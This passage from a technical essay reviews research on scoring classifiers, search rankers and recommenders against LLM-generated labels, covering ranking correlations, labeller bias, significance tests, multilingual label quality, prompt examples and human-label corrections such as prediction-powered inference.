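*Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels too poor to replace human annotation can still rank classifiers. It used one Spanish dataset of online posts (DETESTS) and two English ones (HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, or MHS). Each post's gold label was the majority vote of three people. Between 26% and 29% of the posts were hate speech. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled the same posts. The prompt asked for "True" or "False" without defining hate speech.

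The researchers simulated classifiers instead of training them. They started with a perfect classifier, which returns the gold labels, and made worse ones by randomly flipping a percentage of its answers. They scored every classifier on the gold labels and on each LLM's labels, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau (τ). This is the share of classifier pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and a τ of 0.8 means that a tenth of the pairs are swapped.

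The table also gives Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how well each LLM agreed with the human majority. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Labeller | Dataset | κ with human majority | τ between rankings | Average gold F1 minus silver F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo | DETESTS | 0.309 | 0.952 | 0.041 |
| Nemo | HateXplain | 0.343 | 0.964 | −0.074 |
| Nemo | MHS | 0.296 | 0.949 | −0.006 |
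| Llama 3.1 | DETESTS | 0.048 | 0.931 | 0.357 |
| Llama 3.1 | HateXplain | 0.029 | 0.846 | 0.338 |
| Llama 3.1 | MHS | 0.023 | 0.788 | 0.351 |
| DeepSeek | DETESTS | 0.042 | 0.893 | 0.342 |
| DeepSeek | HateXplain | 0.005 | 0.419 | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek | MHS | −0.017 | −0.747 | 0.351 |

Nemo's labels ranked the classifiers almost perfectly. Scores based on Llama's labels were about 0.35 too low on average but still ranked the classifiers fairly well. On MHS, DeepSeek's labels mostly gave the worse classifiers higher scores. Piot and colleagues conclude that carefully chosen LLM labels can support model comparison, provided someone checks the correlation on the dataset in question, which requires human labels.

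Nemo's average F1 difference understates the error because the published algorithm keeps the signs when averaging, which lets overestimates cancel underestimates. Given Nemo's κ and the share of hate speech, a perfect classifier could have scored an F1 of at most 0.64 on Nemo's labels in any of the three datasets. The average is close to zero only because those labels overrated many of the bad classifiers.

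### Why random mistakes are easy to rank

Random flips have no connection to the labeller's mistakes. If the labeller's accuracy is A and a classifier has a share e of its answers flipped, its expected silver accuracy is

A − (2A − 1) × e.

This falls steadily as e rises whenever A is above one half, so any labeller that is right more than half the time ranks these classifiers correctly. That is true whichever posts the labeller gets wrong, even if they include every ironic post.

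F1 requires slightly more than beating chance. If p is the prevalence and q is the share of posts that the labeller marks, the expected silver F1 falls with more flips only if

labeller's precision > (p + q) / (1 + 2q).

At a prevalence of 25%, a labeller that marks posts at random has a precision of 0.25. To rank the classifiers correctly, a labeller needs a precision of 0.27 if it marks 5% of posts, 0.33 if it marks 25% and 0.39 if it marks 60%. Below these thresholds, the order reverses, because classifiers with more flips mark more posts and so overlap more with the labeller by chance.

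With random flips, then, τ should be 1 or −1. Values in between mean that the silver scores were so close that luck in which answers got flipped changed their order. Llama's labels on MHS were barely better than random and still reached a τ of 0.788, so the test was easy.

A high τ can also hide a tiny spread of scores. On HateXplain, Nemo missed 620 hate posts and raised 7,175 false alarms. By those counts, a perfect classifier would score 0.58 on Nemo's labels and a coin flip 0.55, compared with 1.00 and 0.37 on human labels. (The paper's error counts for Llama and DeepSeek imply a κ above 0.5, which contradicts the table. Labellers that good would have ranked the classifiers almost perfectly, so the low κ values are probably right.)

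### Why real models are harder

When a team compares two classifiers by accuracy on a yes-or-no task, only the items they disagree on affect which one scores higher. Suppose A and B disagree on 100 of 1,000 posts, and A is right on 60 of those. If the labeller is right 90% of the time whichever classifier is correct, its labels match A on 58 posts (54 of the 60 where A is right and 4 of the 40 where B is right) and B on the other 42, so A still leads.

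Now suppose B tends to make the same mistakes as the labeller. The labeller is right on 90% of the posts where B is right, but on only 60% of the posts where A is right. Its labels match A on 36 + 4 = 40 posts and B on 60, so B scores higher. The labeller could still be right on 97% of all 1,000 posts. Assuming that labels flip at random excludes this case, but real models can behave this way, and in the English keyphrase test Curie overtook XLM-R despite a much lower gold F1.

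Search research offers better evidence because it ranks real systems. A search test collection contains queries, documents and labels for how relevant each document is to each query. Many studies use collections from TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations. Systems are often scored with nDCG, which is higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared artificial and real systems in one experiment, with Google's Gemini models as labellers. Six artificial rankings came from the human labels: one perfect ranking and five with deliberate swaps. The eight real systems were BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and seven rerankers, which use a language model to reorder BM25's results. The three larger Gemini models gave these values of τ against the human labels:

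| Systems ranked | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Six artificial rankings | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| All fourteen | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.12 to 0.14 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels placed all seven rerankers above the perfect ranking in both years. The perfect ranking lost points wherever Gemini's labels differed from the human assessors' labels, while the rerankers probably made many of the same mistakes as Gemini. For the eight real systems alone, Gemini 1.5 Pro's τ, calculated from the published scores, is 0.86 in 2019 and 0.79 in 2020. Its labels therefore ranked similar systems fairly well but misranked systems of different kinds.

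The same problem can arise without an LLM. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tried labelling a passage as relevant whenever its BM25 score was high enough. The resulting system rankings had a negative τ with the human rankings, because the labels favoured systems that resembled BM25. Labels based on text embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, agreed poorly with human labels on two of the collections but still gave a τ above 0.85. Agreement on individual items is therefore a poor predictor of whether labels will rank systems correctly.

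### Close contenders

Including weak systems makes a ranking look more reliable because almost any labels can separate them from good ones. In 2024, researchers analysing a TREC evaluation reported a τ of 0.89 between rankings based on human labels and rankings based on labels from UMBRELA, an LLM-based tool, and concluded that such labels could replace human ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated τ for the best systems only. They also simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results before the same labels scored it.

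| Systems compared | τ, systems as submitted | τ, after reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top 20 systems, the two sets of labels ranked 24% of pairs differently. The system that came first on UMBRELA's labels was fifth on human labels. One team had built a system around LLM relevance labels to exploit the scoring, and it came fifth on UMBRELA's labels but 28th on human labels.

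Reordering with UMBRELA improved the systems' scores on human labels, but it made UMBRELA's own scores nearly useless for comparing the systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but only between 0.68 and 0.72 on human labels.

People had judged only 27 queries, and the best systems had similar scores, so a second group of human assessors might also have ranked them differently. The τ of 0.51 therefore can't be attributed entirely to the LLM. Even so, a team developing a new leading system could not have relied on these labels to show that its system was better.

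### Significance tests on silver labels

Teams often use a significance test to decide whether a small lead is real. The test estimates how often the choice of test items alone would produce a lead of that size between equally good models. It assumes the labels are correct, so it cannot detect labels that favour one model.

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, are equally accurate on gold labels, but B shares more of the labeller's mistakes. They disagree on 10% of messages, and the silver labels match B on 6% and A on 4%. With 500 messages, that is 30 against 20, which could easily be chance. With 5,000 messages, it is 300 against 200, and under the standard test a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Because machine labels are cheap, they encourage the use of large test sets, which make a false lead like this one look more certain.

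Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 labels with human labels on five years of TREC data. When systems were scored with nDCG, the two sets of labels gave similar rankings, with a τ between 0.80 and 0.90. They then tested every pair of systems for a significant difference. Of the pairs with no significant difference on human labels, 54% to 94% had one on GPT-4's labels, depending on the year and the measure.

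Part of the reason was that GPT-4 had labelled more queries than people had, between 146 and 618 per year compared with between 43 and 82, and a larger sample can detect smaller differences. When the researchers used equal numbers of queries, the false positive rate fell to between 36% and 72%.

Even these lower figures probably exaggerate the harm. The human and GPT-4 labels covered different queries, so the two tests would sometimes have disagreed even with perfect labels. For example, if two systems truly differ and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the difference, the GPT-4 test will detect it in half of the cases that the human test misses, and these correct results will count as false positives. The study did not compare two sets of human-labelled queries, which would have shown how much disagreement comes from using different queries.

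*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* avoids this problem by using the same queries for both kinds of label. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels missed a difference between two rerankers that was highly significant on human labels. In both years, they also showed a significant difference between a reranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one built on FLAN-UL2, another Google model, but the human labels did not. In 2020, the FLAN-UL2 reranker scored slightly higher on human labels (0.718 to 0.699), while the Gemini 1.5 Flash reranker scored higher on Gemini's labels (0.933 to 0.917).

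### Recommenders and legal search in 2026

Newer studies report high correlations when the systems being ranked have little connection to the labeller. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) used Llama 4 Scout to predict how much 500 people would like particular films, based on each person's past ratings, a summary of their tastes, or both. They then used these predictions as labels to rank recommendation algorithms, none of which was built on an LLM.

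On films that the users had actually rated, τ was between 0.92 and 1.00, even though the predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.6 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. The most accurate labels, based on past ratings alone, had an average error of 0.62. Adding the summary raised the error to 0.91 but also raised τ. On a dataset of popular books, τ ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. The systems included one that recommended items at random, which would rank near the bottom under any reasonable labels.

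In ordinary use, a recommender suggests many films that the user has never rated. When Llama also labelled those, τ fell to between 0.77 and 0.82. The usual human reference counts every unrated film as a bad recommendation, so the drop doesn't show that the labels were worse. Otero and Parapar consider some change in the ranking desirable for the same reason, but they had no human ratings of those films to show that the new order was better.

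*NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) had a stronger human reference. Four experts from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts judged Portuguese legal documents for 46 queries. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 labelled the same 812 query-document pairs, each with two prompts. The researchers then ranked 15 search systems with the experts' labels and with the models' labels.

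| Measure | What it rewards | τ for LLM labels | τ for one expert's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | Relevant documents near the top of the first ten | 0.81–0.92 | 0.54–0.94 |
| MRR | An early first relevant document | 0.83–0.94 | 0.77–0.92 |
| Precision at 10 | Share of the first ten that are relevant | 0.79–0.87 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Recall at 10 | Share of relevant documents in the first ten | 0.77–0.85 | 0.16–0.92 |

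The reference ranking used the average of the four experts' judgments. Fernandes and colleagues adopt a convention that treats two rankings as practically equivalent if τ is 0.9 or more and noticeably different if it is below 0.8. Rankings based on LLM labels often reached 0.9 for nDCG and MRR but never for precision or recall, the two components of F1. This is a reason for caution when ranking models by F1, although precision and recall would be unstable with any labels here because there were only 46 queries and few relevant documents per query.

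The LLMs often did better than a single expert, but the comparison is partly unfair to the experts. The two with the lowest correlations had left 87 and 99 pairs unjudged, while the LLMs labelled every pair. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of BM25, so the ranking contained fewer independent comparisons than one of 15 unrelated systems would. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) later tested Jev, the classifier-like grader described earlier, on the same collection and found a τ of 0.92 for nDCG and 0.90 for MRR.

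### Which comparisons are safe

If one model's lead in accuracy is large enough, wrong labels cannot have reversed the ranking. Each wrong label can at most take a point from one model and give it to the other, so if the labeller is wrong on a share E of the test items, the silver and gold leads differ by at most 2E. For example, if the labeller is wrong on 3% of items, a model with a silver lead above 6 percentage points is the better one, even if the two models are related to the labeller in different ways.

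Smaller leads usually hold too if neither model has a special connection to the labeller, because the labeller's mistakes then lower both scores about equally. The film study fits this description, and the hate speech simulation roughly does. So do many common choices, such as comparing two training settings for the same small model, as long as both versions learned from human labels. F1 has no equally simple limit. In the earlier example of a very rare class, scoring with labels that were 90% correct ranked a useless classifier above a perfect one.

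Silver labels are a poor basis for choosing between closely matched models, and a statistically significant difference doesn't make the choice safer. They are worse when only one of the models was built on the labeller, trained on its output or made from a related model. A lead for that model is weak evidence that it is better, while a lead for the unrelated model is more convincing because the bias probably works against it.

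## How language and prompt change the quality of the labels

When a team scores one classifier in several languages, both factors in the product rule, the classifier's gold F1 and the labeller's, can differ between languages. This is because LLMs' training data contains much more text in some languages than in others, and prompts are often in English even when the data is not.

Suppose complaints are rare and the classifier has a silver F1 of 0.72 in Spanish and 0.60 in Italian. If errors are independent, each of these situations would produce those two scores:

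| Situation | Classifier's gold F1, Spanish / Italian | Labeller's gold F1, Spanish / Italian |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is worse in Italian | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| The labeller is worse in Italian | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.75 |
| The labeller is much worse in Italian, and the classifier is better | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.70 |

In the first situation, the company should pay for Italian training labels. In the second, it has no more reason to buy them for Italian than for Spanish, and in the third, it has more reason to buy them for Spanish. XLM-R's silver scores in the 2023 keyphrase test had this problem because they ranked the four languages by how well GPT-4 handled them, not by how well XLM-R did.

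Differences in human labeling guidelines can also make disagreement more common in one language than another. Suppose the company had trained its classifier on labels from both countries, and the Italian staff had counted requests for a corrected invoice as complaints while the Spanish staff had not. The classifier would learn a different rule for each language, but the LLM would apply the single rule in its prompt. The two models would then disagree more often in Italian, even if each applied its own rule correctly.

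### How well GPT-4 matched native speakers

The early evidence comes from tests in which GPT-4 rated generated text. Rating text is a different task from writing an answer key, but in these tests people and the model answered the same questions in many languages.

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's ratings with more than 20,000 human judgments in English and eight other languages. Three people rated each text on five questions, such as whether it sounded right to a native speaker. In English, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a weighted F1 of 0.97 against 0.98). The gap was wider in Japanese (0.78 against 0.91) and Czech (0.82 against 0.89).

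GPT-4 gave the top score in most cases, including many where people gave lower scores or disagreed. Because people also rated most of the texts highly, a rater that always gave the top score would often have agreed with them. Hada and colleagues then shuffled a tenth of the words in some texts to test whether GPT-4 would lower its score for language quality. It never lowered that score for Chinese or Japanese documents written from a short prompt. Flexible word order might explain part of this, but a rater that overlooks scrambled text could also overlook a bad model. The researchers advised checking an LLM against human judgments in each language before relying on it.

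In a follow-up, *METAL*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) built a more balanced test by asking GPT-4 to write both good and deliberately bad summaries. They collected 100 summaries in each of ten languages, and three native speakers rated each one. The table shows six of the languages and two of the five questions. The human figures are the average agreement between pairs of annotators.

| Language | Sounds natural: GPT-4 | Sounds natural: people | Summarises well: GPT-4 | Summarises well: people |
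|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Swahili | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Japanese | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Bengali | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

GPT-4 was very poor at judging whether Bengali sounded natural, and the older GPT-3.5 did better, at 0.44. But when GPT-4 judged whether a summary covered the main points, its agreement was lowest in English out of all ten languages, and far lower than in Swahili. A team therefore can't assume that a labeller will do well in a language because it is widely used online, or that a check on one task will hold for another task in the same language.

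The evaluated model's accuracy may vary across languages even more than the labeller's. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) tested GPT-4 and classifiers trained on human labels on four tasks in eight languages. Three of the tasks used translations of the same sentences, so differences in content can't explain much of the gap between languages. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-4 prompted without examples was 13 percentage points more accurate in its best language than in its worst. For the classifiers trained on human labels, the gap was between 17 and 29 points. One classifier sorted 90% of English voice commands correctly but only 58% of Arabic ones.

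A low silver score in one language may well reflect a weak classifier, but the classifier and the labeller tend to be weak in the same languages. Arabic, for example, was the worst language for most of the models on the three tasks with translated sentences. When both the classifier and the labeller are weak, the silver score falls by more than either weakness alone would cause.

In *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills*, Nemkova, Ubani and Albert (2025) had five LLMs mark which of 1,000 Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine mentioned human rights violations. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of 0.84. But 966 of the posts were in Russian and only 34 in Ukrainian, so that score is almost entirely a result for Russian, and the study adds little evidence on how language affects label quality.

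### When the human labels differ by language

Collecting gold labels in every language would settle most of these questions, provided that the people in each language applied the same standard. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested this with their customer-service texts annotated for personal information. When an expert's labels replaced the official ones, the change in score varied widely by language, as these strict F1 scores for one annotator's answers show:

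| Language | F1 on official labels | F1 on expert's labels | Change | Agreement between the two annotators (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.948 | 0.901 | −0.047 | 0.855 |
| Chinese | 0.943 | 0.873 | −0.071 | 0.878 |
| Hindi | 0.903 | 0.827 | −0.076 | 0.730 |
| Swedish | 0.895 | 0.888 | −0.008 | 0.728 |
| Polish | 0.894 | 0.858 | −0.036 | 0.849 |
| Arabic | 0.865 | 0.809 | −0.056 | 0.717 |

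The answers look almost 0.05 better in Chinese than in Swedish on the official labels, but slightly worse on the expert's labels. This reversal could be chance, because the 95% interval for the Swedish change runs from a fall of 0.066 to a rise of 0.074. But the Hindi and Chinese changes are clearly real, and large enough to distort a comparison between languages.

One cause was the way the company settled disagreements. A third person reviewed 61% of the Hindi texts but only 25% of the Polish ones. When the two annotators disagreed and no third person reviewed the text, the official labels almost always followed the first annotator. This happened in 16.5% of the Arabic texts and 4.2% of the Chinese ones. The way disagreements were settled can't be the main cause in Chinese, where the second annotator's score also fell by 0.060. The Chinese expert probably followed different conventions from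 both annotators.

Most of the disagreement was about where a span starts and ends, for example whether a name includes the title or a phone number includes the country code. When two annotators marked the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type at least 95% of the time in every language. A company could therefore narrow the gap between languages by settling such questions in writing before labeling starts.

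### What examples teach a labeller

A few worked examples in the prompt can show an LLM the same conventions, such as where a span ends ("support" or "support team"), which category a doubtful case belongs to, and what form the answer should take. Vajjala and Shimangaud found that some LLMs added explanations to as many as 10% of their answers despite instructions not to, and the scoring counted those answers as wrong.

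Examples also affect how often the labeller answers "none". If every example contains a complaint, the labeller may start to find complaints in texts that have none. Something like this seems to have happened in the Telegram study with a very small Llama model of about a billion parameters. With a Russian prompt and no examples, its F1 was 0.26. With examples, its recall rose to 0.99, but its precision was only 0.52. Since 517 of the 1,000 posts were actually positive, the model must have marked about 98% of all posts as positive. Its F1 rose to about 0.68, which looks like a large improvement but is the same score it would get by marking every post as positive.

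The best recent evidence on including examples in the prompt for an extraction task comes from *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026). Its dataset contains 2,987 English sentences from court judgments and UN resolutions, with 8,094 marked references of seven kinds, such as treaties, case citations and "soft law" (declarations and plans that don't bind states). The researchers gave nine LLMs a full glossary of the labels and tested each first without examples, then with five. They picked the examples by hand to show the boundaries between labels. One example mentions a binding convention on small arms, a non-binding programme on the same subject and a numbered resolution.

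Every model improved, by between 0.005 and 0.148 in micro-F1, which pools the counts for all seven labels. Skura and colleagues also fine-tuned XLM-R-large on about 2,100 of the sentences, and it reached a gold F1 of 0.849. The last two columns apply the product rule to XLM-R-large to show what the improvement would mean for a team using the LLMs as labellers. These are predictions that assume independent errors, and Skura and colleagues did not test them.

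| Labeller | Gold F1, no examples | Gold F1, five examples | Predicted silver F1 of XLM-R-large, no examples | Predicted silver F1 of XLM-R-large, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.723 | 0.871 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.793 | 0.873 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.827 | 0.861 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
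| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.698 | 0.757 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

In 2023, GPT-4 with 100 examples did much worse than a smaller version of XLM-R at extracting keyphrases. Here, the best LLMs with five examples did slightly better than the fine-tuned model. If the errors were independent, their labels would still understate that model's F1 by about 0.11. Without examples, the choice of labeller would matter more, and Sonnet's labels would understate F1 by more than 0.2.

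A single example provided most of the benefit. On a separate set of sentences, four of the LLMs averaged 0.763 with no examples, 0.836 with one and 0.846 with either three or five. GPT-4 may still have benefited from 100 examples in 2023, because the task and the model were different and Du and colleagues drew their examples at random. Skura and colleagues picked their examples by hand but didn't compare them with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the selection. To pick useful contrasts, a team also needs to know where the labeller goes wrong, which it can learn by checking some of the labels by hand.

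### What examples did not fix

The gains were mostly in categories that depend on a convention. With five examples, Opus 4.6's F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.71 for soft law and from 0.60 to 0.85 for domestic law. The dataset counts European Union directives as domestic law, which a model could hardly guess from the label's name. The glossary stated this rule, but an example was apparently more effective. The soft law figures are based on only 37 references, though the improvement is too large to be chance.

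For case citations, however, F1 fell in four of the nine models when the published examples were added, including Opus 4.6, which went from 0.64 to 0.61. Some case citations run to more than 30 words or symbols, and the labeller has to mark the whole citation as one span. The examples include one of these long citations, but one example doesn't ensure that a model can apply the rule to a long and complicated passage.

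Examples also seem unlikely to make up for a model's weak grasp of a language. In the 2023 study of GPT-4 as a rater, Hada and colleagues added two to six human-rated examples to each prompt and found no significant change in agreement. Five Bengali examples can show an LLM what the annotators want, but not what sounds natural in Bengali. *IntLawNER* is entirely in English, so it doesn't test how much examples help current models in languages they handle less well.

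Examples also can't settle a question on which the human annotators disagree. If an example comes from an annotator with unusual habits, the labeller may copy those habits across the whole test set. If the labeller and the evaluated model both misread a kind of message that no example covers, that shared mistake will remain.

Translating the prompt doesn't reliably improve the labels. Vajjala and Shimangaud kept their prompts in English because translated ones had done worse in early trials. Nemkova and colleagues concluded that Russian prompts generally worked better for Russian posts, but GPT-4's best result, also the best in the study, came from an English prompt without examples.

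### High agreement that hides a failed category

*IntLawNER* also allows a direct comparison of silver and gold spans, because human reviewers made the gold labels by correcting the output of a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The agents chose the sentences and marked the references, using the same glossary and guidelines as the human annotators. Of the 8,094 gold spans, 7,250 (89.6%) are silver spans that the reviewers did not change. The reviewers changed the label of 201, the boundaries of 289 and both for 29, and they added 325 that the agents had missed.

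The agents therefore missed only 4% of the references completely. Simpler tools did much worse. The researchers had first run search patterns and a standard tagging program over 468,000 sentences to find promising ones. For 57.3% of the gold spans, these tools never produced the same wording with the same label.

Skura and colleagues calculated a Cohen's kappa of 0.964 between the silver and gold labels, but only for spans with matching boundaries, which leaves out every missed reference and every wrong boundary. With those errors included, the micro-F1 is about 0.90 and the macro-F1 is only 0.753. A perfect extractor would get the same F1 scores against the silver labels.

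| Kind of reference | Gold spans | F1 of the silver labels | F1 of Opus 4.6 in the later test, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | 3,026 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Treaty | 1,641 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Resolution | 1,322 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Domestic law | 1,208 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Case citation | 622 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Soft law | 192 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Court instrument | 83 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

Court instruments are standing documents such as a court's rules of procedure. The agents applied this label 282 times, but the gold set has only 83 court instruments, and just 8 match exactly, mainly because the agents confused these documents with decisions in particular cases. The set-up may have encouraged this mistake. In the log of a pilot run, one agent asked for more court instruments because they were rare, and another then chose a sentence in which it had counted a court order as one, although the glossary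 treats orders as case citations. The same model did far better on this label in the later test, where it had no quota to fill.

For treaties, domestic law and soft law, by contrast, Opus 4.6's original labels match the gold set much better than the labels it produced afresh in a later test. That test used a different prompt and only a fifth of the sentences, which may explain some of the gap. But the reviewers also started from the original labels, which probably biased the gold set towards them. If the reviewers had labelled the sentences from scratch, the silver labels would probably have scored below 0.90.

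A team that reported only kappa or micro-F1 would not have noticed that one of its seven categories was useless, because errors in a rare category barely affect an average over all spans. The same can happen with a language that makes up a small part of a multilingual test set, so a team needs to check the labels separately for each category in each language.

### Trying several models and prompts

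Changing the model, the wording of the prompt or the examples in it changes the labels slightly. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices change a conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 LLMs and five to seven prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels.

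Labels from GPT-4o, the most reliable of the 18 models tested, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%. Baumann and colleagues average the two error rates, 26% and 36%, into an overall risk of 31%. For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%. Some of these conflicts would also arise between two groups of human annotators, because a few changed labels can move a borderline result across the threshold for significance. The risk was highest near that threshold but remained substantial for clear-cut results.

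A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68.3% of the real differences, some combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction. Even with only the seven best models, a false difference was possible in 69.7% of cases.

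Whether the prompt contained examples accounted for only 0.1% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model could explain. This can be consistent with the large gains in *IntLawNER* because the model included the labeller's F1 as a separate factor, so any benefit that examples brought by raising F1 was attributed to F1. Only 21 of the 199 prompts had examples. Even a high F1 did not guarantee the right conclusion, since on one task some labels with a weighted F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong one half the time.

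None of these tests involved scoring a classifier, so their percentages don't apply to silver F1. But a comparison between two languages has the same form as the manifesto test, with two groups of texts and a labeller that may make more mistakes in one of them. A team scoring a classifier is also just as free to choose its prompt. If it tries ten prompts and keeps the one that gives the highest silver F1, it has picked the labels that agree most with the classifier, and those labels may also share the most mistakes with it. The team should choose the prompt by comparing the labels with human ones before it scores the classifier.

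Baumann and colleagues recommend recording every combination tried and reporting the results from all of them. For silver scores, a wide spread would mean that the result depends on the prompt. A narrow spread is less informative. If the classifier scores about 0.60 in Italian with every prompt, the cause could still be that the labeller is weak in Italian whatever the prompt.

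## Getting a usable estimate: a few human labels, or disagreement between trained copies

A company that sees a low silver score in Italian can have people label a small random sample of Italian messages to find out whether the classifier or the labeller is at fault. The sample also shows how far the silver score is off, so the company can correct it. Du and colleagues recommended another approach, without a machine labeller. They trained several copies of the same model and estimated its F1 from how often the copies agreed. This method needs human labels in other languages, but not in the new one.

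### Adding the measured error back

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for combining a few human labels with many machine predictions. To estimate a classifier's accuracy, a team would:

1. score the classifier against silver labels on a large set of messages;
2. draw a smaller random sample from the same traffic, and have both people and the labeller label it;
3. subtract the classifier's silver accuracy on the sample from its gold accuracy on the sample;
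4. add that difference to the silver accuracy from step 1.

The result is right on average however bad the silver labels are, because the silver error in a random sample is, on average, the same as in the large set. Chance still affects both parts of the estimate. With N messages in the large set and n in the sample, the variance is

Var(silver score) / N + Var(gold score − silver score) / n,

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. Since N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

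In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) checked such intervals on machine translation data where people had scored every output. They hid most of the human scores and estimated the difference in quality between two systems. Intervals based only on an LLM's scores were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

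F1 isn't an average over messages, so the team has to correct the parts of the formula given earlier, which *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) also uses:

F1 = 2 × TP / (messages the classifier flags + true complaints).

The team can count the flagged messages without any labels. Only TP and the number of true complaints need correcting.

### A worked example

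Suppose the labeller and the classifier both process 10,000 Italian messages. The classifier flags 1,800, the labeller flags 2,000, and 1,500 are flagged by both, so the silver F1 is 3,000 / 3,800 = 0.79. People then label another 400 messages from the same traffic and disagree with the labeller on 26 of them.

| | Labeller: complaint, people: other | Labeller: other, people: complaint |
|---|---|---|
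| Classifier flagged it | 3 | 7 |
| Classifier did not flag it | 12 | 4 |

Among the flagged messages, people found 7 complaints that the labeller had missed and rejected 3 that it had marked, a net gain of 4 true positives. The large set is 25 times the size of the sample, so the team adds 100 to the 1,500 and gets a TP of 1,600. Over both rows, people added 11 complaints and rejected 15, a net loss of 4, which lowers the number of complaints from 2,000 to 1,900. The corrected F1 is

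2 × 1,600 / (1,800 + 1,900) = 0.865.

For the interval, each of the 400 messages gets a value that measures how much its correction moves the F1. The value is zero where people and labeller agree. Elsewhere it is

(gold − silver) × (2 × flagged − F1) / 0.37,

where gold, silver and flagged are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and 0.37 is the denominator of the F1 as a share of all messages. The spread of these values, plus a small contribution from the 10,000 messages, gives a margin of ±0.067. The interval runs from just under 0.80 to 0.93.

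The team could instead have calculated F1 from the 400 human labels alone. If the sample is typical, so that this also gives 0.865, the margin is narrower, at ±0.059. The silver labels made the estimate less precise because the labeller was wrong on 26 of the 400 messages and the classifier on only 20, so the correction added more noise than it removed.

A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the silver labels a weight λ:

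estimate = gold score on the sample + λ × (silver score on the large set − silver score on the sample).

A λ of 1 gives the full correction and a λ of 0 ignores the silver labels. The best value depends on how strongly the silver and gold scores correlate across messages. Here it is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to ±0.051 and puts the lower end of the interval at 0.81. Using human labels alone, the same precision would take about 520 of them. A company that requires 0.80 can launch, although it would not have done so based on the raw silver score.

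### Rare categories need a different sample

These intervals assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) derives the same kind of variance formula for F1 but advises against such intervals with fewer than a few hundred items. For F1, the number of positives matters more than the number of items. If 1% of messages are complaints, a random sample of 400 messages will contain about four complaints.

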